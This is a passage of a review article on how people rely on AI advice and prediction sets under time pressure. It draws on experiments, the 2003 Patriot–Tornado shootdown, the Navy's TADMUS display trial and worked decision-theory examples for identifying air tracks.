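| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster than those who answered first, and about as accurate. If another case is always waiting, 20 minutes of work at these average speeds would earn about 22 points with advice first, 17 with own answer first and 14 with no AI. For a single aircraft, seeing the advice first saves 14 seconds but makes people more likely to repeat the machine's mistakes.

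Swaroop and colleagues' main hypotheses fared as follows.

| Hypothesis | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure changes how people use the different arrangements | Limited support | Supported |
| With advice first, people overrely more under time pressure | Not supported (p = 0.13) | Supported (p = 0.008) |
| Early overreliance predicts later overreliance | Supported | Supported, with and without timers |
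| People overrely more on advice shown first if they get it only some of the time | Not tested | Supported without timers, not with them |

The support for the first hypothesis is weaker than it looks in the table. Swaroop and colleagues point out that advice first was significantly faster than the other arrangements with timers but not without them, but this doesn't establish that the timers changed the gap. Timers reduced the time per question by 35 seconds with advice first and by 24 seconds with own answer first, and the 11-second difference has a standard error of about nine seconds. The reductions look more distinct as percentages (46% and 30%), but it would take a larger experiment to establish whether they differ.

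People who followed bad advice more than most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, which could be useful for training. In the first experiment, however, behaviour in the opening block predicted later behaviour when that block had timers, but there was no detectable link when it had none (p = 0.64), though this test covered only 41 people. An instructor who wants to know which operators will overrely under time pressure should probably watch them work with a timer. Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people in advance.

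Swaroop and colleagues also explored whether some people benefit from having to answer before they see the advice. On hard, timed questions, people in the mixed group who tended to overrely on advice scored about 55% when they saw it first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. Swaroop and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it would need a follow-up study before it could justify giving different operators different displays.

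Each piece of advice was a single recommendation, so the results apply only indirectly to prediction sets. They are most relevant to singletons, which also give a person one answer to accept or reject. A wrong singleton would probably mislead more people under time pressure than without it. With a longer set, a person still has to choose an answer. The puzzles also showed every relevant fact on the screen, and nobody had prior knowledge to draw on. A trained operator has that knowledge, as well as a radio and a flight plan.

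### Why hurried people follow advice

Following a machine that is less accurate than oneself need not be careless. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ measures the time and effort of working out the answer. Suppose the person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 70%. If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.3, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.8 − 0.3/2 = 0.65, so the person does better to accept it. If γ and β are both 10, the threshold rises to 0.785 and the person does better to work out the answer.

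This suggests that high stakes protect against overreliance, but only if the penalty for taking time to think stays low. For a crew facing a possible missile, every second of delay may itself be dangerous, which raises λ along with the stakes.

Relying more on automated advice sometimes helps. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. The greater dependence improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone.

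### Experts against the clock

Time pressure can make even experienced people rely more on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

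The AI may not have caused all of that rise. The scale counts any change from the person's first estimate, in either direction, as movement toward the advice. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which would raise the figure even if people ignored the AI. No group repeated the task without the AI to check for this.

The countdown did not make harmful reversals more common. Both with and without it, 19 of 280 estimates moved from the correct side of a 25% treatment-testing threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points against 19.4), but 19 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit.

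The timing of the advice mattered a great deal for trauma clinicians. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 of them on 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real ones. The clinicians listened to a spoken report averaging 91 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a screen collected the findings as they came in. In others, it also gave recommendations at the end of the report, and a quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

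The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with findings and recommendations as with no support (p = 0.01), and neither kind of support slowed the clinicians down. But in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Answers that clinicians settled on during the report were also more accurate in this condition (64%, against 55% with findings alone), although the two screens were identical up to that point. The recommendations may therefore explain only part of the gain.

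Mastrianni and colleagues compare two earlier experiments in which time pressure seems to have made people more likely to stick with whichever answer came first. In one, people saw an AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's.

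If that also holds for lists, a ranked prediction set might work much like a single label under a tight deadline, because people would read only the first entry. Radiologists often agreed with a wrong first entry in a list of five even without a strict deadline. An unranked set would avoid favouring the classifier's top choice, but people might choose whichever entry was at the top of the screen.

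There is little military evidence on this point. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes. They report no effect of AI advice or time on how often people attacked, but they don't report how often people followed wrong advice. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI advice, and when they had only 4 seconds.

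### How much time extra options take

Hick's law, named after the psychologist William Edmund Hick, describes how the time to make a practised choice grows with the number of options. For n equally likely options,

T = b · log₂(n + 1),

where T is the average time to respond and b is a constant that depends on the person and the task. The classic case is pressing the right key when one of several lights comes on. The extra 1 allows for uncertainty about whether to respond at all.

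If b in Hick's law is 0.15 seconds, one option takes 0.15 seconds, three take 0.30, seven take 0.45 and fifteen take 0.60, so each rough doubling adds 0.15 seconds. In the image task of the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, prediction sets averaged 1.68 classes and the fixed lists had three. Under Hick's law, the prediction sets would save only about 0.09 seconds, which would be easy to miss when people also have to look at a picture and read names.

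The law is a poor guide when people have to search or think. Someone reading an unfamiliar, unordered list has to go through it name by name, so search time grows roughly in proportion to the list's length. The law also doesn't cover the time needed to tell an airliner from a military transport in haze, which depends on how alike they look. In a lenient system, a short set doesn't necessarily reduce n, because an operator may still be considering every type of aircraft.

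Research on choice overload, the idea that too many options can make people worse off, is less reassuring. In *Testing the boundaries of the choice overload phenomenon*, Haynes (2009) had people read descriptions of either 3 or 10 prizes and choose one to try to win in a draw, with either limited or extended time to decide. Those with 10 prizes and limited time found the decision more difficult and frustrating than any other group. People who chose from 10 prizes were also less satisfied with their choice than those who chose from 3.

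Feeling rushed may matter as much as the time available. Inbar, Botti and Hanko (2011), in *Decision speed and choice regret*, offered people one chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30. When the experimenter stood waiting, people regretted their choice more with 30 chocolates than with 6. When the experimenter told them to take their time and left the room, the difference disappeared. In another experiment, everyone had two minutes to choose a film, and a fast metronome made people with the larger selection feel more rushed and regretful than those with the smaller one. That result is fragile because the interaction was no longer significant when the researchers put back ten people they had excluded as outliers.

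These choice overload experiments studied preferences, which have no right answer, and measured feelings rather than errors. A frustrated operator can still identify an aircraft correctly. The larger selections also held 10 to 45 unfamiliar items, while many prediction sets hold two or three names that an operator knows well. Choice overload is therefore more relevant to the sets of 91 classes that people saw with badly damaged photographs than to a choice between two aircraft types.

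### The experiment still to be done

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied both the use of prediction sets and the time allowed for an answer. Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still no clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty, even leaving deadlines aside. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 volunteers five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs into 16 classes. The photographs came from the same collection that the strict-system experiment used, but the AI gave single labels with a rough confidence level, and everyone had the same time limit. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time available and whether people could use a language model early or late, but did not test sets.

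A direct test would show people the same cases with a single label, a single label marked "unsure" when the classifier has close alternatives, a top-3 list or a prediction set. Researchers should test each display with no deadline and with enforced limits of, say, 5 and 15 seconds, and count missed deadlines as failures to answer rather than exclude them. The lists and sets should have the same coverage, and results should be reported separately for singletons, longer sets and sets that lack the true class. Otherwise, if people accept singletons quickly and correctly, the overall results could hide a growing number of errors on the hard cases.

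Such a test would need about 500 people in each of four groups to have 80% power to detect a deadline halving the advantage of sets over lists. This assumes that sets beat lists by half a standard deviation without a deadline, about what Cresswell and colleagues found. Testing everyone with and without a deadline would take fewer people, but Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment shows that people who have learned to hurry may not slow down again. It would be safer to keep each person in one deadline condition and vary the display.

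Trained operators are too scarce for a test of that size, so it would probably have to use volunteers. A smaller experiment could then check the most important results with operators handling several tracks at once. The operators could see the prediction set either alongside the sensor picture or after giving a first answer.

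## Identification aids in simulated combat and air defence

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the British inquiry, the computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these very broad criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer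 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry listed several other causes, so nobody can know whether a second possible classification on the screen would have stopped the crew from firing.

### What "unknown" stands for

One of those causes was a missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. In this military system, a ground station or aircraft sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

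The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the crew did not know about, probably in its power supply. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer still treated the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

Identification aids for infantry have the same weakness. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. The aid can then show "friend", but without an answer it can only show "unknown". This label is in effect a set that includes enemies, civilians and friends whose transponders have failed, and the aid cannot narrow the set even in clear cases.

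How worrying an "unknown" should be depends on who is nearby. The next table uses invented figures for an aid that gets an answer from 80% of friends and from nobody else.

| 100 people the soldier meets | "Friend" shown | "Unknown" shown | Enemies among the unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 40 | 60 | 83% |
| 90 friends, 10 enemies | 72 | 28 | 36% |
| 40 friends, 10 enemies, 50 civilians | 32 | 68 | 15% |

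The equipment is equally good in all three rows, so a designer can't print one reliability figure beside "unknown" for every setting. A figure measured in a training exercise without civilians would be badly wrong in a town. The change in the mix of people is enough to cause the kind of distribution shift that breaks a conformal guarantee.

A soldier who relies on the aid sensibly should change how much visual evidence to demand before deciding that someone is an enemy. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the soldier should decide "enemy" when

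P(what the soldier sees | enemy) / P(what the soldier sees | not an enemy) > P(not an enemy | "unknown") / P(enemy | "unknown").

The right-hand side is 10/50 = 0.2 in the first row, 18/10 = 1.8 in the second and 58/10 = 5.8 in the third. If shooting a friend or civilian is ten times as bad as missing an enemy, all three thresholds rise tenfold. Researchers can therefore measure reliance on such an aid through response bias, a person's overall readiness to answer "enemy". Response bias should change when the meaning of "unknown" changes, even if eyesight and skill stay the same.

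*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry* (2003) examined how poor visibility and the reliability of an automatic identification aid affect a foot soldier's hurried decision to fire. In a US Army test of the same two factors, neither significantly affected how many threat targets people missed. Mounting the aid on an M16A2 rifle also caused no practical increase in average reaction time. These results are mildly encouraging for simple aids, but missing a threat is only one of two possible errors, and the aids are mainly meant to prevent the other, firing on friends.

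Some methods are designed to give the operator more information than the word "unknown". *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) describes an automated process for tracking targets beyond the horizon, designed to handle imprecise evidence, evidence that may belong to a different object, conflicting sources and identities missing from the computer's list. In a transferable belief model, the computer divides a total belief of 1 among single classes and groups of classes. For example, it might assign 0.5 to the group {military transport, patrol aircraft}, 0.2 to airliner and 0.3 to the full list of four types. The belief that the aircraft is military is then at least 0.5 and could be as high as 0.8.

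A softmax layer would have to divide the 0.5 between the transport and the patrol aircraft, even if no sensor had distinguished them. Here the computer can leave it undivided, and the 0.3 is the belief that remains entirely uncommitted. The model can also assign some belief to "none of these", which neither softmax scores nor ordinary prediction sets allow. But an operator would have only a few seconds to interpret a range from 0.5 to 0.8, which may be harder than reading two names.

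### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on advice about aircraft, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), recruited about 9,000 members of the public, roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

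After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds with part of the aeroplane hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In some rounds the first answer was final. In the others, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained.

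The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right. If they split right and wrong advice evenly, an adviser described as extensively tested was right only half the time, and the participants had no way to find out.

People changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so random advice would contradict the first answer about half the time. People therefore switched in at most about 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them. The well-tested human adviser persuaded people most often. Among advisers still in training, the AI was more persuasive than the human.

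Describing the adviser as extensively tested had a small effect, raising the rate of changed answers by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. Harder rounds raised it by 3.5 and 4.1 points, respectively. But the harder rounds always came last and hid one feature completely, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. With a feature hidden, the picture was no longer enough to tell friend from enemy. Participants still had to choose one, although "unknown" would often have been the best answer.

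Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in whether experience with AI affects reliance on it. They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to be in between. They measured familiarity (having heard or read about AI), knowledge (two quiz questions), and experience (programming and using AI products), and combined the three into an index. The next table shows the predicted share of rounds in which people changed their answer after AI advice.

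| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall match the prediction, and a plot of the unadjusted averages has a similar shape. The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the combined index, which ran up to about 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical model also included a squared term, which produces a single smooth hump even if the true pattern is more complicated.

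A more basic problem is that changing an answer isn't the same as overreliance. Changing was correct when the advice was right. Even when it was wrong, many people had good reason to listen, because someone who is close to guessing should accept advice from a well-tested system. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5.

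People took some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The best performers also paid more attention to how the AI was described, changing their answer about 20% of the time for the well-tested AI and 16% for the one in training.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for military personnel in studies of aircraft identification, because fairly junior staff do this work and there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public, but a later experiment found that the two groups do differ.

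### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same aircraft task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main comparison covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

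| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the better measure of overreliance because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even though they probably had more opportunities to be misled. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets had scored better in practice.

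The reason for the difference is uncertain. West Point teaches cadets about AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues think this may help, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task than the public, came from one country instead of nine, and took part three years later, when AI tools were much more common. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. None of those factors predicted overreliance on its own, including AI background, which was emphasised in the earlier experiment.

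Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people refuse good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. Their counting method seems to undermine this conclusion. They counted advice as followed only if a person changed their answer to match it, so someone who was already right when the AI agreed with them could not count as following it. The analysis should leave out such cases but seems to include them. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each and had AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 1,592 in the analysis. If only contradictory advice had counted, the total would have been about half that. The 45% rejection rate is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot, and it doesn't show that the cadets undervalued the AI.

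The description of the adviser had more effect on the cadets than on the public. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (These come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the cadets' rate is clearly lower in both.)

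Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-placed trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. The result shows that future officers act on statements about reliability, so a false or outdated statement, such as "95% coverage" displayed during a distribution shift, could mislead them.

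Cadets are closer to air-defence operators than online volunteers are, but they had not yet served as officers, and few would have identified aircraft for a living. The task was also simpler than an operator's. Each round had one still picture, two possible answers and a single recommendation, which appeared after the person had answered. The study therefore gives no direct evidence on lists or prediction sets. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) address the related question of how inaccurate recommendations affect trust when people control combat drones that fly alongside a piloted fighter. But the labelling experiments showed that people can trust a display more without making better decisions.

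### Evidence for and against a threat

After the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed. The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In the 1990s the programme produced, among other things, a prototype display for the two main decision-makers in a ship's combat information centre, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer.

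Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) first studied how officers decide. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* reports that in 87% of exchanges of information about a situation, officers matched it to something familiar. In another 12%, they built a story to explain what they saw. In demanding simulations, experienced teams confused similar track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sometimes stuck to their first view of a threat whatever happened next. Most of these problems concern what a track has been doing, so a list of candidate names wouldn't have helped with them.

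Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the display as it stood at the time of testing. The upper half was for quick decisions. It showed the selected track's current data, a graph of its past height and range with the reach of its weapons and the ship's, and a chart of which responses were due and when. The lower half had more detail:

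- **Basis for assessment** gave the computer's view of whether the track was a threat, with the evidence for that view, the evidence against it and the assumptions needed to accept it.
- **Comparison to normal values** used coloured squares to show which of the track's features fitted a typical threat or non-threat, which did not, and which were unknown.
- **Track priorities and alerts** ranked the tracks that needed attention and showed the latest event for each.

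The assumptions are the most unusual part. An officer might, for example, have to assume that an ambiguous aircraft was carrying a weapon in order to treat it as a threat. Seeing that assumption written down could prompt the officer to send a friendly aircraft to check.

### What eight Navy teams did with it

Morrison and colleagues tested the display with eight expert Navy teams in a simulated combat information centre. All four scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, in which many tracks arrived in a short time and several had intentions that were hard to judge. Each team did two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

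| Measure | Effect of adding the display |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks that teams picked out, early and midway | More (p < 0.05) |
| Critical tracks that teams picked out, late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p < 0.05) |
| Warnings to tracks, or targeting them with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer (p < 0.05) |

Five independent experts had decided which tracks were critical. The teams without the display eventually caught up, but finding these tracks earlier still matters because it leaves more options, such as a radio call or a closer look. The drop in spoken exchanges suggests that officers could read on the screen what they would otherwise have had to ask.

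These results deserve weight because they are among the few in this field from experienced military officers working on a realistic task under time pressure. However, the small sample limits their precision. For instance, the test on spoken exchanges seems to treat 16 pairs of runs as independent, though they came from only eight teams.

Morrison and colleagues report that officers rated the basis for assessment highly as a way to avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but they give no count of mistaken engagements, the error that prompted the programme. Faster action against real threats doesn't imply fewer attacks on airliners, because a display that made officers more suspicious of everything could also speed up that action. The number of warnings and radar targeting didn't change, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a more suspicious crew would probably have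 done both more often.

The researchers did not test the parts of the display separately, so it is unclear which part helped. Observers checked once a minute what the officers were looking at, and found them using the new display 66% of the time. The officers mostly used the upper half, which showed current data, track history and planned responses. They said the evidence lists in the lower half helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read, but the measured gains may have come mainly from the graphs. The officers did not like the coloured squares, and the designers dropped them from the next version.

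### How reasons differ from class names

A prediction set lists the identities that remain possible, while the basis for assessment gives the reasons one of them seems likely and what would have to be true for it to be wrong. With only the set {anti-radiation missile, friendly jet}, the operator knows that there is doubt but not how to resolve it. If the basis for assessment includes "no IFF reply", with the assumption "any friendly aircraft here has a working transponder", the operator can see where the identification is weak and try another check, such as asking a neighbouring unit.

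In the Tornado case, that unit might have known more. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio link through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. A list of candidate names might have given them a reason to ask for that information, but could not have supplied it.

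Lists of reasons take longer to read than lists of names, and a long one can look convincing even if every item comes from the same sensor. For example, a track's speed, height and descent may all fit a missile, but all three describe the same flight path. The TADMUS evidence lists also had no coverage guarantee, and they sorted tracks only into broad categories such as threat and non-threat, so an officer could not use them to identify the type of aircraft.

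The TADMUS design also kept the choice with the officers. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish command displays, which tell people what to do, from status displays, which show the situation and let people draw their own conclusions. Theirs was a status display, except for the chart of planned responses, which mixed the two types. Officers could always call up the raw data. After the trial, they asked for even more control, including the ability to override the computer's threat assessments and priorities, as a lenient system would allow.

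A designer could combine the two approaches by showing a short prediction set with the one or two facts that best separate its members. For the missile and the jet, these might be the missing IFF reply and whether the track is following a published return route. The Tornado was following its airfield's published speed and height procedures when it was hit.

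## A worked example of an air track with two possible identities

Suppose a classifier sorts air tracks into hostile strike aircraft, airliners and friendly military aircraft, and for one track it shows the 99% prediction set {hostile strike aircraft, airliner}. The crew must still choose whether to engage or hold fire. Engaging an aircraft that is not hostile has a loss of 1,000, holding fire against a hostile one has a loss of 200, and a correct action has no loss. All figures for this track are invented.

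With calibrated probabilities, which match how often each identity turns out to be true, the crew could compare the average cost of each action. At 0.95 for hostile and 0.05 for airliner,

engage: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

hold: 0.95 × 200 = 190

so engaging is cheaper. The two actions cost the same when (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 200, where p is the probability that the aircraft is hostile. That gives p = 1,000/1,200 = 0.833. The result depends heavily on the costs. If shooting down an airliner cost 20,000, the break-even probability would be 0.990, and a crew at 0.95 should hold fire.

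### The same set under different rules

The set leaves out the probabilities. It could be the same if they were 0.05 for hostile and 0.95 for airliner, in which case the expected loss would be 950 for engaging and 10 for holding. A crew that has only the set must estimate the probabilities some other way.

It could give both names equal weight. Engaging then costs 500 and holding 100, so the crew holds.

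The crew could also plan for the worst identity in the set. The largest possible loss is 1,000 if it engages and 200 if it holds, so again it holds. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that this worst-case rule is optimal for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants the best result they can guarantee with probability 1 − α. In finance, this guaranteed level is called value at risk.

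Value at risk does not account for how bad the outcomes outside its guarantee are. For the track with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, the 5% chance of hitting an airliner is too large to exclude at a 99% guarantee, so engaging counts as a loss of 1,000 and the crew holds. At a 90% guarantee, that 5% falls within the excluded 10%. Engaging then counts as 0 and holding as 200, so the crew would engage even if hitting an airliner carried a loss of a million. For people who want the lowest average loss, Kiyani and colleagues point to calibrated probabilities instead.

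A third kind of operator starts from experience. In this airspace, 10% of tracks are hostile, 60% are airliners and 30% are friendly, and the operator checks the set against those figures. Hullman and colleagues describe how such a person might update. The classes in the set keep their old proportions but now share a probability of 0.99, and the classes outside it share 0.01:

hostile: 0.10/(0.10 + 0.60) × 0.99 = 0.141

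airliner: 0.60/(0.10 + 0.60) × 0.99 = 0.849

friendly: 0.01

Engaging costs (0.849 + 0.010) × 1,000, or about 859, and holding costs 0.141 × 200, or about 28.

Hullman and colleagues suggest this as a plausible account of how people reason, and they consider it a mistake. This reasoning applies the coverage rate to a single set. It also leaves the odds at six airliners to one hostile aircraft, as they were before the classifier processed the track, although this particular set may be evidence for one or the other. To use that evidence, the operator would have to know how often the classifier produces this set for each type of aircraft.

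Suppose the classifier outputs this prediction set for 40% of hostile aircraft, 1% of airliners and 0.1% of friendly aircraft. Among 10,000 tracks, the set then appears for 400 hostile aircraft, 60 airliners and 3 friendly aircraft. Hostile aircraft make up 86% of these tracks, so engaging has a lower expected loss than holding. If the set appeared for 5% of airliners, the hostile share would be 57% and holding would have the lower expected loss.

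| How the crew decides | Probability of hostile | Cost of engaging | Cost of holding | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.95 | 50 | 190 | Engage |
| Equal weight to each name | 0.50 | 500 | 100 | Hold |
| Worst identity in the set | – | 1,000 | 200 | Hold |
| Set checked against past experience | 0.14 | 859 | 28 | Hold |
| Known set frequencies, 1% of airliners | 0.86 | 136 | 173 | Engage |
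| Known set frequencies, 5% of airliners | 0.57 | 431 | 114 | Hold |

This is why Hullman and colleagues call the best use of a set underdefined. Someone who wants the lowest average loss can determine which action to take from a calibrated probability and a list of losses, but not from a set and the same list. They don't think this rules out prediction sets, since people may not make ideal use of probabilities either, and softmax scores often aren't calibrated. But a designer who gives a crew only a set leaves them to work out part of the decision rule themselves.

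### When only "hostile" is left

The worst-case rule is at its most dangerous with a singleton. If the set is {hostile strike aircraft}, the worst cost of engaging within the set is 0, so the rule always leads to engagement and takes no account of the 1% of sets that miss the true class. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, criticise it for this reason and add a second term:

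cost of an action = worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside the set − worst cost inside the set).

The added term applies only when the worst loss outside the set is greater than the worst loss inside it. It changes nothing for the two-name set, which already allows for the worst mistake, engaging a non-hostile aircraft. For the set containing only "hostile", engaging has a loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and holding has a loss of 200, so the crew still engages. If the loss from shooting down an airliner were 50,000, the loss for engaging would be 500 and the crew should hold, although the screen shows only "hostile". With a 1% error rate, the decision changes once the loss from the worst outside mistake is more than 100 times the loss from letting a hostile aircraft through.

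The derivation assumes that the 1% applies to each kind of input separately. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that this is generally impossible to ensure, and they apply the rule to ordinary sets with marginal coverage. In their tests, it still leads to fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule. But the error rate for a particular kind of track could be high enough to change the decision. If 30% of {hostile} singletons were wrong in some weather, the expected loss from engaging would be 300, even with the original loss of 1,000 for a wrong engagement.

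### Information the classifier never had

A classifier's probability is calibrated only with respect to the information the classifier was given. Hullman and colleagues show that a person who has other evidence can do worse by trusting that probability over their own knowledge.

At a probability of 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1 that the aircraft is hostile. Suppose the operator then hears a routine position report on the civil frequency that is 30 times as likely to come from an airliner as from a hostile aircraft. The odds become 19 to 30, so the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls to 0.39. The expected loss is then 612 for engaging and 78 for holding. The break-even odds are 5 to 1, so any report more than 3.8 times as likely to come from an airliner would have made holding the better choice.

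This calculation assumes that the radio report and the classifier's errors are unrelated. If the classifier already used the track's climb, an operator who lowers the odds because the track is climbing like an airliner may be counting the climb twice. Showing the crew which sensors the classifier used helps them avoid this.

A bare set gives operators no starting odds to adjust when new evidence arrives. For example, two operators might see the same set, {hostile strike aircraft, airliner}, hear the same radio, and agree on how serious each kind of mistake would be. The aircraft then ignores repeated warnings, which is 20 times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for any other. The operator who gave both names equal weight now puts the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 0.95 and engages. The operator who checked the set against past experience puts it at 0.77 and holds fire.

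Hullman and colleagues' ideal is a probability that stays correct for every combination of the person's estimate and the machine's. Building one would require many tracks with known identities, and a record of what trained operators with all their usual sources thought each track was at the time.

### Paying for more evidence

The crew can also wait and find out more. Hullman and colleagues treat this as one more action with its own cost. In the example, the crew could make a radio call that 80% of airliners answer and that no hostile aircraft can answer convincingly, then engage if nobody replies. Let r be the chance that a hostile aircraft attacks before the call is finished. With the probabilities at 0.95 and 0.05, the average cost is

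0.05 × 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.95 × r × 200 = 10 + 190r.

The 10 is the loss from airliners that fail to answer. Engaging at once gives a loss of 50, so the call is worth making when r is below 0.21.

| Time left | Chance that a hostile aircraft attacks first | Cost of calling first | Saving over engaging at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2% | 14 | 36 |
| 1 minute | 10% | 29 | 21 |
| 20 seconds | 30% | 67 | None |

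The crew can use the set to choose which check to make but not to decide when to stop checking, because that depends on the 0.95 and the 0.05. Under the worst-case rule, the crew never engages while "airliner" remains in the set, so it would keep checking for as long as an answer might help and then hold fire. This policy is reasonable for a peacetime patrol but could be fatal for a ship under attack.

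### How 99% coverage can miss every friendly aircraft of one kind

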